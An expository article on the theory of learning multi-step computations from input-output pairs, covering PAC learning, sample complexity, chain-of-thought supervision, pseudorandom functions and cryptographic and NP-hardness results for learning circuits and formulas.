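# The hardness of learning multi-step computations from inputs and outputs alone

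## What does it mean to learn a function from examples?

Computational learning theory is the branch of computer science that studies which functions a machine can learn from examples, and how many examples and how much computing it needs. There can be a large gap between having enough examples to determine a function and being able to compute it from them. A million or two examples may be enough that any candidate that fits them is nearly the same function, yet nobody may know a feasible way to find it. The gap is widest for functions that take many steps to compute, when the learner sees the input and the final answer but not the steps in between.

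Language models have made it common to have only inputs and outputs to learn from. In one test, *RECAST* (2026), a paper on reconstructing the hidden reasoning of commercial models, queried a reasoning model whose provider keeps the reasoning private. The model used 9,949 tokens (the word fragments in which such systems read and write), but the provider returned only the final answer. Anyone who wants to train a second model on such exchanges has the questions and answers but none of the work in between, which may run to thousands of tokens per answer.

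Training on input-output pairs alone is called end-to-end supervision. The sequence of intermediate results between the input and the answer is called the trace, or chain of thought, and training on data that also include the trace is called intermediate supervision. How much the trace helps depends on the definition of learning, and nearly all of the theory uses one that dates from 1984.

### Valiant's definition

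Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, set out to study learning as computability theory studies calculation, by fixing a precise model and finding out what is and isn't possible in it. Valiant defined learning as acquiring a program for a task without anybody writing that program into the machine. The machines had to provably learn whole classes of concepts, the classes had to be rich enough for general knowledge, and the computation had to finish in a polynomial number of steps, meaning a number below some fixed power of the problem size. At size $n = 100$, the polynomial $n^3$ is a million, while the exponential $2^n$ has 31 digits.

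That last demand was the new one. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, recalls that earlier theories had approached learning through computability or statistics. Valiant's theory, by contrast, treated both the amount of data and the running time as central.

The modern form of the definition is as follows. Inputs are strings of $n$ bits, and a target function $f$ gives each of them the label 0 or 1. The learner knows a class $\mathcal{C}$ of candidate functions that contains $f$, but not which member $f$ is. Some unknown probability distribution $\mathcal{D}$ produces the inputs, and the learner receives independent random pairs $(x, f(x))$. From these it works out a hypothesis $h$, a labelling rule of its own. An algorithm PAC-learns the class (the letters stand for "probably approximately correct") if for every target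 in $\mathcal{C}$, every distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and every choice of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ between 0 and 1, it outputs with probability at least $1-\delta$ a hypothesis satisfying

$$\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}[h(x) \neq f(x)] \leq \varepsilon.$$

The accuracy parameter $\varepsilon$ allows the learned rule some error, because very rare inputs may never appear in training. The confidence parameter $\delta$ covers the chance of a very unrepresentative sample. (Valiant's original version used one parameter for both purposes and also let the learner query an oracle.) Training and testing use the same distribution, so in Servedio's illustration, an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat in the savannah gets no guarantee in a rainforest. The algorithm is efficient if its running time is polynomial in $n$, $1/\varepsilon$, $\log(1/\delta)$ and the size of the target, and if its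 hypotheses are quick to evaluate, so that the learner can't defer the hard computation until test time.

Some classes are easy in this sense. One is the class of conjunctions, which are rules such as "bit 3 is 1 and bit 7 is 0". The learner starts with the conjunction of all $2n$ possible conditions on $n$ bits. For each input labeled 1, it removes every condition the input violates. With four bits, the positive example 1100 removes "bit 1 is 0", "bit 2 is 0", "bit 3 is 1" and "bit 4 is 1". The conditions that remain after all the examples form the hypothesis. Over 100 bits there are $3^{100}$ conjunctions, about $5 \times 10^{47}$, and the algorithm finds a good one in a single pass through the examples without listing them all.

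### The number of examples and the time to use them

Why should a rule that fits the past examples do well on new ones? For a finite class $\mathcal{H}$ of hypotheses the argument takes a few lines. Call a rule bad if its error exceeds $\varepsilon$. A bad rule agrees with one random example with probability less than $1-\varepsilon$, and with $m$ independent examples with probability less than $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. There are at most $|\mathcal{H}|$ bad rules, so the chance that even one of them survives all $m$ examples is at most $|\mathcal{H}|e^{-\varepsilon m}$. This is no more than $\delta$ as soon as

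$$m = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|\mathcal{H}| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

With that many examples, any rule in $\mathcal{H}$ that fits all of them will do, however the learner found it. The number of examples needed depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm, which is proportional to the number of bits needed to write down one member. For conjunctions over 100 bits, with $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.01$, the formula gives about 11,400 examples.

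Boolean circuits form a much richer class. A Boolean circuit is a loop-free network of simple gates. Each gate reads two bits, from the inputs or from other gates, and outputs one bit. The output of the last gate is the answer. The circuit's size is its number of gates. Its depth is the longest path from an input to the output, which is the time the computation takes if gates work in parallel wherever they can. For example, 99 XOR gates are enough to determine whether 100 bits contain an odd number of ones (an XOR gate outputs 1 when its two inputs differ). The circuit has depth 99 if the gates are wired one after another, but depth 7 if they are arranged like a knockout tournament.

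Anything that is quick to compute can be computed by a small circuit. Trevisan (2008) shows in *Notes for Lecture 2*, from a course on computational complexity, that a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) that takes $t$ steps can be turned into a circuit with on the order of $t^2$ gates, so every polynomial-time computation has circuits of polynomial size.

The same notes count circuits by writing down, for each gate, where its two inputs come from and what type it is. For a circuit with 100 inputs and 1,000 gates, each wire has 1,100 possible sources, which takes $\log_2 1100 \approx 10.1$ bits. There are 16 types of two-input gate, since a gate has to answer 0 or 1 to each of four input combinations, and naming the type takes 4 bits. That makes about 24.2 bits per gate and 24,200 bits for the circuit. So $\ln|\mathcal{H}|$ is about $24{,}200 \times 0.693 \approx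 16{,}800$, and at 1% error and 99% confidence the formula asks for

$$m \approx 100 \times (16{,}800 + 4.6) \approx 1.68 \text{ million examples.}$$

Fewer than two million examples are therefore enough for any function that 1,000 gates can compute. This is a small dataset by the standards of modern machine learning. The number is small because the target is restricted to small circuits. If the target could be any function of 100 bits, the same formula would give nearly $10^{32}$ examples.

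Finding the circuit is the hard part. Checking one candidate is quick, since running 1,000 gates on 1.68 million examples takes 1.7 billion gate operations. But there are about $2^{24{,}200}$ descriptions to check, a number with more than 7,200 digits. A machine that had tested a billion billion circuits a second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than $10^{36}$.

This count is somewhat too high because it includes the same circuit many times. Beame and Sabharwal (2004) point out in *Circuit Complexity and the Polytime Hierarchy* that descriptions which differ only in how they number the gates describe the same circuit, and 1,000 gates can be numbered in 1,000! ways. Dividing by 1,000! leaves about $2^{15{,}700}$ circuits. This lowers the number of examples to about 1.1 million but doesn't make the search meaningfully easier.

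Learning can be easy even when there are too many candidates to try, as it was for conjunctions. Circuits would have a similar shortcut if P equalled NP. P is the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. Fitting a circuit to data is an NP problem because a proposed circuit is easy to check. As Servedio notes, any proof that small circuits are hard to learn must therefore assume something at least as strong as P ≠ NP. Valiant had already seen evidence in cryptography that no shortcut exists, because a good cipher is easy to compute with the key and infeasible to imitate without it.

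Valiant also concluded that if the learnable classes are as narrow as they seem, the only way to teach a complicated concept is to build it up from simple ones. A good teacher would have to "identify, name, and sequence these intermediate concepts in the manner of a programmer". This is an argument for intermediate supervision, made forty years before anyone trained a language model on its own reasoning steps. A learner who saw the output of every gate in a circuit could fit the gates one at a time, whereas they are hard to work out from the final output alone.

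### What the learner has to deliver

The definition leaves open what form the hypothesis takes. A proper learner must output a hypothesis from the same class as the target, so if the target is a 1,000-gate circuit, the hypothesis must be one too. An improper learner may use any rule that is quick to evaluate, and this freedom can make an otherwise infeasible learning problem feasible.

The standard example of a class that seems hard to learn properly is the class of formulas that join three conjunctions with OR. Servedio sketches the argument, which uses the problem of colouring a graph's vertices with three colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. Each example has one bit per vertex. Each vertex gives a positive example with a 0 at that vertex and 1s elsewhere, and each edge gives a negative example with 0s at its two ends and 1s elsewhere. Given a valid colouring,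 the conjunction for each colour requires a 1 at every vertex that does not have that colour. A vertex's example then satisfies the conjunction for its own colour, while an edge's example satisfies none, since at most one of its ends has any given colour. Conversely, any three-conjunction formula that fits the examples yields a valid colouring. An efficient proper learner would therefore solve the colouring problem, and with it every problem in NP, in randomized polynomial time, which hardly anyone believes is possible.

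An improper learner gets around this. The distributive law turns any such formula into an AND of ORs, each with at most three conditions, just as (*a* and *b*) or (*c* and *d*) equals (*a* or *c*) and (*a* or *d*) and (*b* or *c*) and (*b* or *d*). Over 100 bits there are about 1.3 million of these short ORs. If each one is treated as a new input bit, the target becomes a plain conjunction, which the striking-out algorithm learns efficiently. But this takes more data. By the finite-class formula, the learner needs about 33,000 examples if the hypothesis must be three conjunctions, and about 91 million for the wider class. Using more data to make the running time feasible is a common tradeoff in this field. A proof of hardness for proper learners alone may therefore tell us little about neural networks, which are free to represent a function in their own way. Representation-independent results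 matter more because they rule out every efficient learner, whatever form its hypothesis takes.

One can also relax the accuracy requirement. A weak learner only has to predict a yes/no label noticeably better than a coin flip, with an error of, say, $1/2 - 1/n$. In the PAC model, this is not much easier than learning to high accuracy, because a technique called boosting can make the error as low as one likes in polynomial time. Boosting runs the weak learner many times, each time giving more weight to the examples that earlier hypotheses got wrong, and combines the hypotheses by a vote.

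Boosting needs a weak learner that works under every distribution, because the reweighting keeps changing the distribution. Under one fixed distribution, the equivalence between weak and strong learning can fail. Servedio's survey gives the example of monotone functions, whose output never drops from 1 to 0 when an input bit rises from 0 to 1. On uniformly random inputs, an efficient algorithm learns all of them with an advantage over guessing of order $\log n/\sqrt{n}$, and no polynomial-time algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. A theorem that rules out even weak learning is therefore the strongest kind of hardness result, because it shows that an efficient learner can do practically no better than guess.

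### Infinite classes

The finite-class formula does not apply when the rules depend on a real number, because there are infinitely many of them. Such a class can still be easy to learn. An example is the class of rules "answer yes if $x$ is at least $c$", with one rule for each cut-off $c$ on a line. The right measure of such a class is its VC dimension (named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis), the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Cut-off rules can give a single point either label, but none can label the smaller of two points yes and the larger no, so the VC dimension is 1.

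For a class of VC dimension $d$, the number of examples needed, or sample complexity, is

$$\Theta\left(\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\right),$$

where $\Theta$ means "up to constant factors, in both directions". The formula therefore gives a lower limit as well as an upper one: no learner, however much computing power it has, can get by on substantially fewer examples in the worst case. For finite classes the two measures fit together. Labelling $d$ points in all $2^d$ ways takes at least $2^d$ different rules, so $d$ is at most $\log_2|\mathcal{H}|$, or about 15,700 for the 1,000-gate circuits. Neither measure contains any trace of how long it takes to find a good rule.

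### Two kinds of training data

None of this mentions steps yet. The model that most recent theory uses for them comes from Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*. It starts from a next-step rule $f$, which reads a string of tokens from a finite alphabet $\Sigma$ and produces one more token. The rule comes from a base class $\mathcal{F}$. Write $\bar f(x)$ for the string $x$ with $f(x)$ appended. Applying $\bar f$ to the input $T$ times gives the input followed by its trace, and the last token is the answer:

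$$f^{\mathsf{CoT}\text{-}T}(x) = \underbrace{\bar f \circ \cdots \circ \bar f}_{T \text{ times}}(x), \qquad f^{\mathsf{e2e}\text{-}T}(x) = f^{\mathsf{CoT}\text{-}T}(x)[-1].$$

Here $[-1]$ selects the final token, CoT stands for chain of thought, e2e stands for end-to-end, and $T$ is the generation length. The same $f$ applies at every step, just as a language model uses the same weights to generate each token. An earlier model by Malach (2023) allowed a different rule at each step, so there was more to learn in longer computations.

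For example, let the input be four bits, and let $f$ output the XOR of the string's last bit and its fourth bit from the end. On input 1011, both bits are 1, so the first new token is 0. The string is now 10110, and $f$ outputs another 0. From 101100, it outputs 1. After $T = 3$ steps, the trace is 0, 0, 1, and the final 1 correctly indicates that the input has an odd number of ones.

In both versions of the learning problem, some unknown target $f_*$ from $\mathcal{F}$ generates the data, and the learner knows $\mathcal{F}$ and $T$:

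- Under end-to-end supervision each example is a pair $(x, f_*^{\mathsf{e2e}\text{-}T}(x))$. In the toy case the learner sees 1011 and the answer 1.
- Under intermediate supervision each example is the whole string $f_*^{\mathsf{CoT}\text{-}T}(x)$. The learner sees 1011 followed by 0, 0, 1.

The test is the same either way. The learner gets a fresh input without any trace, and its hypothesis $h$ has to satisfy

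$$\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[h(x) \neq f_*^{\mathsf{e2e}\text{-}T}(x)\right] \leq \varepsilon.$$

So any advantage of the trace must come from what it adds during training. End-to-end learning is ordinary PAC learning of the class $\mathcal{F}^{\mathsf{e2e}\text{-}T}$, the set of all input-to-answer functions that rules in $\mathcal{F}$ produce in $T$ steps. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) explains that learning from traces does not fit the PAC definition because the training examples carry side information that is absent at test time. The VC formula therefore does not apply directly to learning from traces, which needs a separate theory.

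For a finite base class, each rule $f$ yields exactly one input-to-answer function, so $\mathcal{F}^{\mathsf{e2e}\text{-}T}$ has no more members than $\mathcal{F}$. A number of examples proportional to $\ln|\mathcal{F}|$ therefore suffices however large $T$ is, even without traces. Joshi and colleagues apply this to computer programs. A program of 10,000 bits is one of about $2^{10{,}000}$, so some 700,000 input-output pairs are enough to learn its behaviour to within 1% error, however long it runs. But finding a short program that fits the data is uncomputable when there is no limit on how long the program may run, meaning that no algorithm can do it in general.

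The model makes three simplifications. It fixes $T$ in advance, though one can pad shorter traces to the same length. It also assumes that some rule in $\mathcal{F}$ fits the data perfectly and that each input has only one right answer. The last assumption suits yes/no questions better than requests for a proof, and Hanneke and colleagues suggest a more general measure of error for tasks with many correct outputs.

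Joshi and colleagues test only the last token. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, 2026) instead counts an output as wrong if any token of the trace is wrong. This standard is stricter, so a guarantee under it also covers the last token, but a guarantee for the last token doesn't cover the whole trace. In the toy case, a learner that writes 1, 1, 1 after the input 1011 passes the last-token test but fails the stricter one, because an earlier token is wrong.

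## Why can a function that is easy to compute be hard to learn?

Ciphers are the oldest examples of functions that are easy to compute and hard to learn. Anyone with the key can encrypt a message quickly. An eavesdropper may know everything about the method except the key, and may have many messages along with their encrypted forms, but if the cipher is secure, this is not enough to encrypt or decrypt a new message.

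### The argument from encryption

Valiant used ciphers in 1984 to argue that small circuits are not learnable. Let $E_k$ be the function that encrypts messages under the key $k$. Suppose the cipher withstands a chosen-plaintext attack, in which the adversary picks messages, sees their encryptions, and uses the results to choose more messages. By Valiant's definition, this means that polynomially many such trials give the adversary no feasible way to find a program that computes or approximates $E_k$. A learner has to find such a program from examples, so no efficient learner can learn $E_k$, even if it can choose messages and see their encryptions, because the attacker can do that too. Encryption is fast, so every $E_k$ has a small circuit, and an algorithm that learned all small circuits would break the cipher.

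Valiant called this "circumstantial evidence", because it depends on ciphers that nobody has proved secure. It also depends on the clause about approximations. A cipher could leave the first bit of every message unchanged and still protect its key perfectly, yet anyone could learn that bit of the output from a few examples. For a function to be hard to learn, its values must be unpredictable, which is a stronger requirement than keeping a key secret.

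Rivest's *Cryptography and Machine Learning* draws further parallels between the two fields. The secret key corresponds to the target function, and the set of possible keys to the class of candidate functions. The types of attack correspond to the ways a learner can get data. An attacker with matching messages and encryptions is like a learner with random examples, and a chosen-plaintext attacker is like a learner who can ask for the label of any input (a membership query).

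In cryptography, the counterpart to sample complexity is Claude Shannon's "unicity distance", the amount of encrypted text after which only one key yields a readable message. It equals the number of bits in the key divided by the redundancy of the language, which Rivest puts at about 2.3 bits per letter for English. A 128-bit key is therefore determined by 56 letters, or a single line of intercepted text, but an attacker with no better method would have to search through $2^{128}$ keys to find it.

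Rivest also notes differences between the fields. A practical codebreaker usually wants the exact key, while a PAC learner needs only a good approximation. A PAC learner must also handle every distribution of inputs, whereas a cipher must normally be secure under every distribution of messages. A class counts as hard to learn if every efficient learner fails for some target under some distribution, so a secure cipher provides more hardness than the definition requires.

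### From one-way functions to functions that look random

The argument becomes a theorem if we replace the trusted cipher with a provably unpredictable function. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali (1983), in *How to Construct Random Functions*, built such functions from one-way functions. A one-way function is quick to compute, but any efficient algorithm has only a negligible chance of finding an input that produces a given typical output. The usual candidate is multiplying two large random primes, which a computer can do quickly, though nobody knows a fast way to recover the primes from the product on an ordinary computer.

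A function that is hard to invert can still have much visible structure. RSA encryption, for example, preserves multiplication, so anyone who knows the decryptions of $x$ and $y$ can multiply them to get the decryption of $xy$. A learner that can choose its questions could exploit such a regularity, so the construction has to remove every regularity that an efficient observer could find.

A truly random function has no pattern for a learner to find. With yes/no labels, such a function is a table of independent coin flips, one for each input. For inputs of 100 bits, the table would have about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ entries, and almost no function of this kind has a small circuit. A pseudorandom function is a workable substitute. A random key of $k$ bits selects one function from a family of $2^k$, and anyone with the key can evaluate it quickly. No efficient observer without the key can tell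 it from a truly random function, even if they can ask for its values at inputs of their choice.

The building block is a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm $G$ that turns a random seed of $k$ bits into $2k$ bits that look random. The precise requirement is that for every efficient randomized test $A$ and every polynomial $Q$, once $k$ is large enough,

$$\left|\Pr_{s}[A(G(s)) = 1] - \Pr_{r}[A(r) = 1]\right| < \frac{1}{Q(k)}.$$

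Here $s$ is a random seed of $k$ bits and $r$ is a string of $2k$ truly random bits. At most one in $2^k$ of the $2k$-bit strings is an output of $G$, so a test with unlimited time could recognize the outputs by trying every seed. The requirement applies only to polynomial-time tests.

Suppose we label input number $n$ with the $n$th bit of a generator's output. There are $2^k$ inputs, so running the generator until it reaches a distant bit would take exponentially many steps. One earlier generator allowed quick jumps to distant bits, but its security proof covered only a single unbroken stretch of the sequence, so it might have been possible to predict some bits from others far away. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali arranged the outputs in a tree instead.

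Write $G_0(s)$ for the left half of $G(s)$ and $G_1(s)$ for the right half. Each half has $k$ bits, so it can serve as a new seed. Put the key $s$ at the root of a binary tree. Below any node with the value $v$, put $G_0(v)$ on the left and $G_1(v)$ on the right. To evaluate the function on an input $x = x_1x_2\ldots x_k$, start at the root and read the input one bit at a time, turning left at each 0 and right at each 1. The value at the leaf is the output:

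$$f_s(x) = G_{x_k}(\cdots G_{x_2}(G_{x_1}(s)) \cdots).$$

Take a made-up generator with three-bit seeds, which are far too short to be secure. Let the key be 011 and the input 101.

| Input bit | Value at the node | Generator's output | Half to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (right) | 011 | 010 110 | 110 |
| 0 (left) | 110 | 001 101 | 001 |
| 1 (right) | 001 | 111 100 | 100 |

The leaf has the value 100. Blum's *Separating Distribution-Free and Mistake-Bound Learning Models over the Boolean Domain* uses the last bit of the leaf as a yes/no label, which here is 0. The input 100 follows the same path for two turns and then goes left, to the leaf 111, so its label is 1. The two inputs differ in one bit and share most of their computation, but their labels come from different halves of a generator output, which look like independent coin flips if the generator is good.

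With a 128-bit key, the tree has about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ leaves, but evaluating the function takes just 128 calls to the generator because it follows only one path. The values along that path, 110 and 001 in the example, are the trace of the computation, and the hardness depends on keeping them hidden.

### Why no efficient test can recognize the tree

The proof is by contradiction and must cover every efficient test, including those nobody has thought of. Suppose some efficient algorithm $T$ can distinguish the tree function from a truly random one by querying its values. One can then use $T$ to build an efficient test that distinguishes the outputs of $G$ from random strings, which contradicts the assumption that $G$ is a pseudorandom generator.

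The construction goes from the tree function to the random function in small steps. In version $i$, all the nodes at level $i$ get independent random strings, and the generator fills in everything below them. For three-bit inputs there are four versions. Version 0 has one random string at the root, so it is the tree function. Version 1 has two random strings, version 2 has four, and version 3 has one at each of the eight leaves, which makes it a truly random function. These mixtures of generated and random values are called hybrids.

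Let $p_i$ be the probability that $T$ outputs 1 when its answers come from version $i$. The total difference is the sum of the differences between neighbours:

$$p_0 - p_k = (p_0 - p_1) + (p_1 - p_2) + \cdots + (p_{k-1} - p_k).$$

If $T$ separates the first and last versions by $\varepsilon$, it separates neighbouring versions by $\varepsilon/k$ on average. Versions $i$ and $i+1$ differ only in how level $i+1$ is filled. Each pair of siblings at that level holds the two halves of a generator output in version $i$, and $2k$ fresh random bits in version $i+1$.

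The new test receives a batch of $2k$-bit strings, which are either all generator outputs or all random. It picks a level $i$ at random from 0 to $k-1$, runs $T$, and answers $T$'s queries itself. Whenever the first $i$ bits of a query have not come up before, the test takes the next string from the batch and writes its halves on the two children of the node those bits lead to. It then applies the generator down to the leaf and returns the value there. It keeps a record so that later queries get consistent answers. If the batch came from the generator, $T$ gets exactly the answers of version $i$, and if the batch is random, those of version $i+1$. Averaged over $i$, the probability of outputting 1 therefore differs by $\varepsilon/k$ between the two cases. Since $T$ makes only polynomially many queries, the batch is small even when level $i$ has too many nodes to store.

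A second argument of the same kind replaces the strings in the batch one at a time and shows that a single string would have been enough. This divides the advantage again, by the number of strings. If $k = 128$ and $T$ asks 1,000 questions and has an advantage of 1%, the advantage against the generator is about 1 in 13 million. For a key of fixed length, this is a loose guarantee. But the advantage falls only by a polynomial factor, and the definition of a pseudorandom generator rules out every advantage that shrinks no faster than the inverse of some polynomial.

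### What a learner cannot do

A successful learner would provide such a test. After the learner makes its queries and outputs a hypothesis $h$, we draw a new random input and check whether $h$ predicts its label. If the function is truly random, the label of any input the learner has not queried is an independent fair coin flip, so no hypothesis can predict it with probability above 1/2. (After $q$ queries, the chance of drawing an input the learner has already queried is at most $q/2^k$.) If the learner did noticeably better than this on the tree functions, checking its prediction would distinguish them from random functions.

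Write $b_s(x)$ for the last bit of $f_s(x)$. For every efficient learner and every polynomial $Q$, once $k$ is large enough,

$$\Pr[h(x) = b_s(x)] < \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{Q(k)},$$

where the probability is over a random key $s$, a uniformly random input $x$ and the learner's own coin flips. Even weak learning is therefore impossible for any efficient algorithm, whatever form its hypothesis takes. The inputs do not have to come from a malicious distribution, since uniformly random ones are enough. The learner fails even if it may ask for the label of any input it likes. And it fails for typical keys, although a proof that a class is hard to learn would need only one bad target for each learner.

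The number of examples is no obstacle. A 128-bit key selects one of $2^{128}$ labelling functions, and for 1% error and 99% confidence the finite-class formula gives

$$m = 100 \times (128 \ln 2 + \ln 100) \approx 9{,}300.$$

Any key that fits 9,300 random examples will almost certainly predict at least 99% of the other labels correctly, but the learner has no feasible way to find such a key.

In the 1986 journal version, Goldreich and colleagues proved a still stronger form of unpredictability. The algorithm first queries the function on as many inputs as its running time allows, then chooses a new input. It is given the correct output for that input and a random string, in random order, and must identify which is which. No efficient algorithm can do this noticeably better than by guessing. They also proved that, for any family of quickly computable functions, being unpredictable in this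 sense is equivalent to passing every efficient test for randomness.

Even approximate prediction of the tree functions is infeasible in this exam, although a short key determines each function, the function is quick to compute, and the learner may run any experiments it has time for. The paper contrasts this with physics, where one might expect that an investigator who can choose the experiments could work out simple laws of nature, at least approximately. It opens with a similar challenge from Alan Turing, who had written a small program for a computer in Manchester that answered any sixteen-figure number with another number within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to an untried number.

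Any class that contains a pseudorandom function family is hard to learn for the same reason. This includes the class of all small circuits and any simpler class that contains such a family.

### What the proof assumes

The tree needs a pseudorandom generator, and the generator needs a one-way function. In 1983, Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali relied on a construction by Andrew Yao that required the one-way function to be one-to-one. The journal version used a broader condition due to Leonid Levin, that the function stay hard to invert when applied repeatedly. Håstad, Impagliazzo and colleagues removed these conditions in *A Pseudorandom Generator from Any One-Way Function* (1999). They also noted that the converse is easy to prove: a generator that doubles the length of its seed is itself a one-way function. Anyone who could recover seeds from its outputs could tell those outputs from random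 strings, which almost never have a seed.

If any one-way function exists, small circuits are hard to learn, but nobody has proved that one exists. An unconditional proof that small circuits are hard to learn would also prove P ≠ NP, since P = NP would make them efficiently learnable.

The learning algorithm would build a circuit description that fits the sample, one bit at a time. For the 1,000-gate circuits, with their 24,200-bit descriptions and a sample of 1.68 million examples, it would first determine whether some description that begins with 0 fits the whole sample. If so, the first bit would be 0, and otherwise 1. It would then choose the second bit the same way, given the first, and so on. Each question belongs to NP, since a fitting description is easy to check, so if P equals NP, each answer takes only polynomial time. The target circuit fits the sample, so a fitting description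 exists, and the algorithm would have one after 24,200 questions. The finite-class formula guarantees that this description predicts well. A learner who doesn't know the circuit's size can try larger and larger sizes until one fits.

The same search would find the key of any pseudorandom function. Valiant asked in 1984 whether P = NP would make all interesting classes learnable. The search shows that it would for classes of small circuits.

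### Is P ≠ NP enough?

P ≠ NP is necessary for learning to be hard, but in 2008 nobody knew whether it was also sufficient. *On Basing Lower-Bounds for Learning on Worst-Case Assumptions*, by Applebaum, Barak and Xiao, showed why the usual methods were unlikely to settle the question.

P ≠ NP concerns only the worst case. It means that every fast algorithm fails on some instances of, say, three-colouring, but these instances could be rare, and there might be no practical way to generate them. Cryptography needs problems that are hard in typical cases but whose creator knows the solution, such as factoring a product of two primes. PAC learning lies in between. The learner has to succeed for the worst target and the worst distribution, but its hypothesis only has to be right on most inputs.

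The colouring argument for three-conjunction formulas does not apply to improper learners, because they could predict the same labels with a circuit that contains no colouring. One might instead try to prove that improper learning is NP-hard by turning each solvable problem into examples that a small circuit can label, and each unsolvable problem into examples whose labels no small circuit can predict.

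Applebaum and colleagues found a general obstacle to this plan. The procedure that turns a problem into examples has to generate them itself, so there is a circuit that takes random bits $r$ and outputs an input $x$ with its label $y$. If one-way functions do not exist, one can usually run the part of the circuit that produces $x$ backwards to find random bits that lead to a given $x$, then feed those bits to the part that produces $y$ to get the label. This predicts the labels without learning the target function, so it can replace the learner in the procedure, which then solves the original problem on its own, at least for typical instances. The procedure can therefore make use of the difficulty of learning only if something like a one-way function exists.

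The consequences of such a proof depend on how it would use the learner. If it turned each problem into a single set of examples, as all earlier NP-hardness proofs for learning had done, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level. This hierarchy is an infinite sequence of complexity classes built on NP, and most researchers believe that all its levels are different. If the proof instead ran the learner in a fixed number of rounds, using earlier hypotheses to choose later examples, it would give a way to convert any NP problem that is hard on average into a one-way function. That would rule out the world that Russell Impagliazzo named Pessiland, in which NP problems are hard on average but one-way functions do not exist. Ruling out Pessiland would be a major breakthrough in cryptography, so a standard argument about learning is unlikely to achieve it.

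These results limit which methods could prove that learning is hard. They give no reason to think that learning is easy if P ≠ NP, and they don't rule out proofs that query the learner over an unlimited number of rounds. The hardness of learning doesn't have to come from one-way functions. Applebaum and colleagues observe that it would also follow if the discrete logarithm problem, or deciding whether two graphs are the same up to relabelling, were hard, even if only in the worst case. Small circuits could be hard to learn even if the hard targets and distributions were different for each learner and nobody could generate them, though such hardness would be useless for cryptography.

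Part of this has changed since 2008. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2025) gave the first NP-hardness results for improper learning of a class of small circuits, but only for learners with a limited number of examples. The class has one function for each logical formula $\varphi$ with $n$ variables. Given $\varphi$ and a position $i$ as input, the function encodes a solution to $\varphi$ (a setting of the variables that makes the formula true) with an error-correcting code and returns the $i$-th bit of the result. If $\varphi$ has no solution, it encodes a string of zeros instead. On all other inputs, it returns 0.

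The VC dimension of this class is 1. A single useful example reveals $\varphi$, and a learner with unlimited time can then solve the formula and work out every label. With a number of examples proportional to $n$, learning is also fast, because the learner can read off most of the encoded solution and use the code to correct the rest. With very few examples, however, an efficient learner would have to solve the formula. To show this, Blanc and colleagues create $m$ examples for a formula by guessing their labels. All the guesses are right with probability $2^{-m}$, and then the learner's hypothesis reveals the solution. When $m$ is proportional to $\log n$, polynomially many attempts are enough. So unless randomized algorithms can solve every NP problem in polynomial time, no efficient learner can succeed with so few examples. As $m$ grows, guessing takes too many attempts, which is how the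 argument avoids the 2008 obstacle. For the same reason, the result does not apply to learners with plenty of data, whereas pseudorandom functions stay hard however many examples the learner has time to read.

More recent work still restricts the form of the hypothesis. In *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size*, Cavalar, de Rezende and colleagues (2026) studied monotone formulas, which combine input bits with AND and OR but never NOT. They assumed that solving logical formulas with $n$ variables takes time exponential in $n$, even with randomness. Under this assumption, learning monotone formulas of size $n$ takes time $n^{\Omega(\log n)}$, which is more than any polynomial, even if the hypothesis may be a much larger monotone circuit. The theorem does not cover learners that may also use NOT gates. Proving hardness without this restriction would be at least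 as difficult as proving that learning general circuits is NP-hard, which Cavalar and colleagues described in July 2026 as "beyond reach at this point in time".

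## How simple can a function be and still be hard to learn?

The class of all small circuits contains every quick computation, including pseudorandom functions, so it is probably too broad to learn. Learning theorists mostly study much simpler rules, such as short logical formulas, decision trees and machines with a limited number of states. Many of these are also hard to learn, although the proofs usually need more specific assumptions than the existence of one-way functions.

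### Hardness for one form of hypothesis

Pitt and Valiant (1988), in *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples*, studied formulas in disjunctive normal form (DNF), which use OR to join conjunctions, called terms. They proved that no efficient learner can find a two-term formula for every two-term target unless randomized algorithms can solve every NP problem in polynomial time.

The three-colouring argument does not work for two terms, because a two-colouring of a graph is easy to find if one exists. Pitt and Valiant instead used an NP-complete problem called set splitting. Given a list of sets, the problem is to colour each element red or blue so that no set is all one colour. The examples follow the three-colouring pattern, with elements in place of vertices and sets in place of edges, so a two-term formula fits them if and only if such a colouring exists. For $k \geq 4$, learning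 $k$-term formulas remains NP-hard even if the hypothesis may have $2k-3$ terms.

But an improper learner avoids the difficulty, as it did with three terms, by using an AND of short ORs as its hypothesis. Pitt and Valiant included this result in the same paper and credited the observation to Ravi Boppana.

Rules such as "at least 5 of these 12 features are present" are also NP-hard to learn if the hypothesis must give equal weight to every feature it uses. If the weights may differ, linear programming finds a good rule in polynomial time.

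### Decryption as the target

Kearns and Valiant, in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (1989, journal version 1994), proved that several simple classes of functions are hard to learn, whatever form the hypothesis takes. Their proofs rely on public-key cryptography, in which Alice publishes a key that lets anyone encrypt messages to her but keeps secret the information needed to decrypt them. An eavesdropper, Eve, can choose a message, encrypt it, and use the encrypted message as an input and the original as its output. This gives her a correct example of decryption even though she can't decrypt messages herself. If she had an efficient learner for decryption functions, she could train it on such examples and then read Alice's messages.

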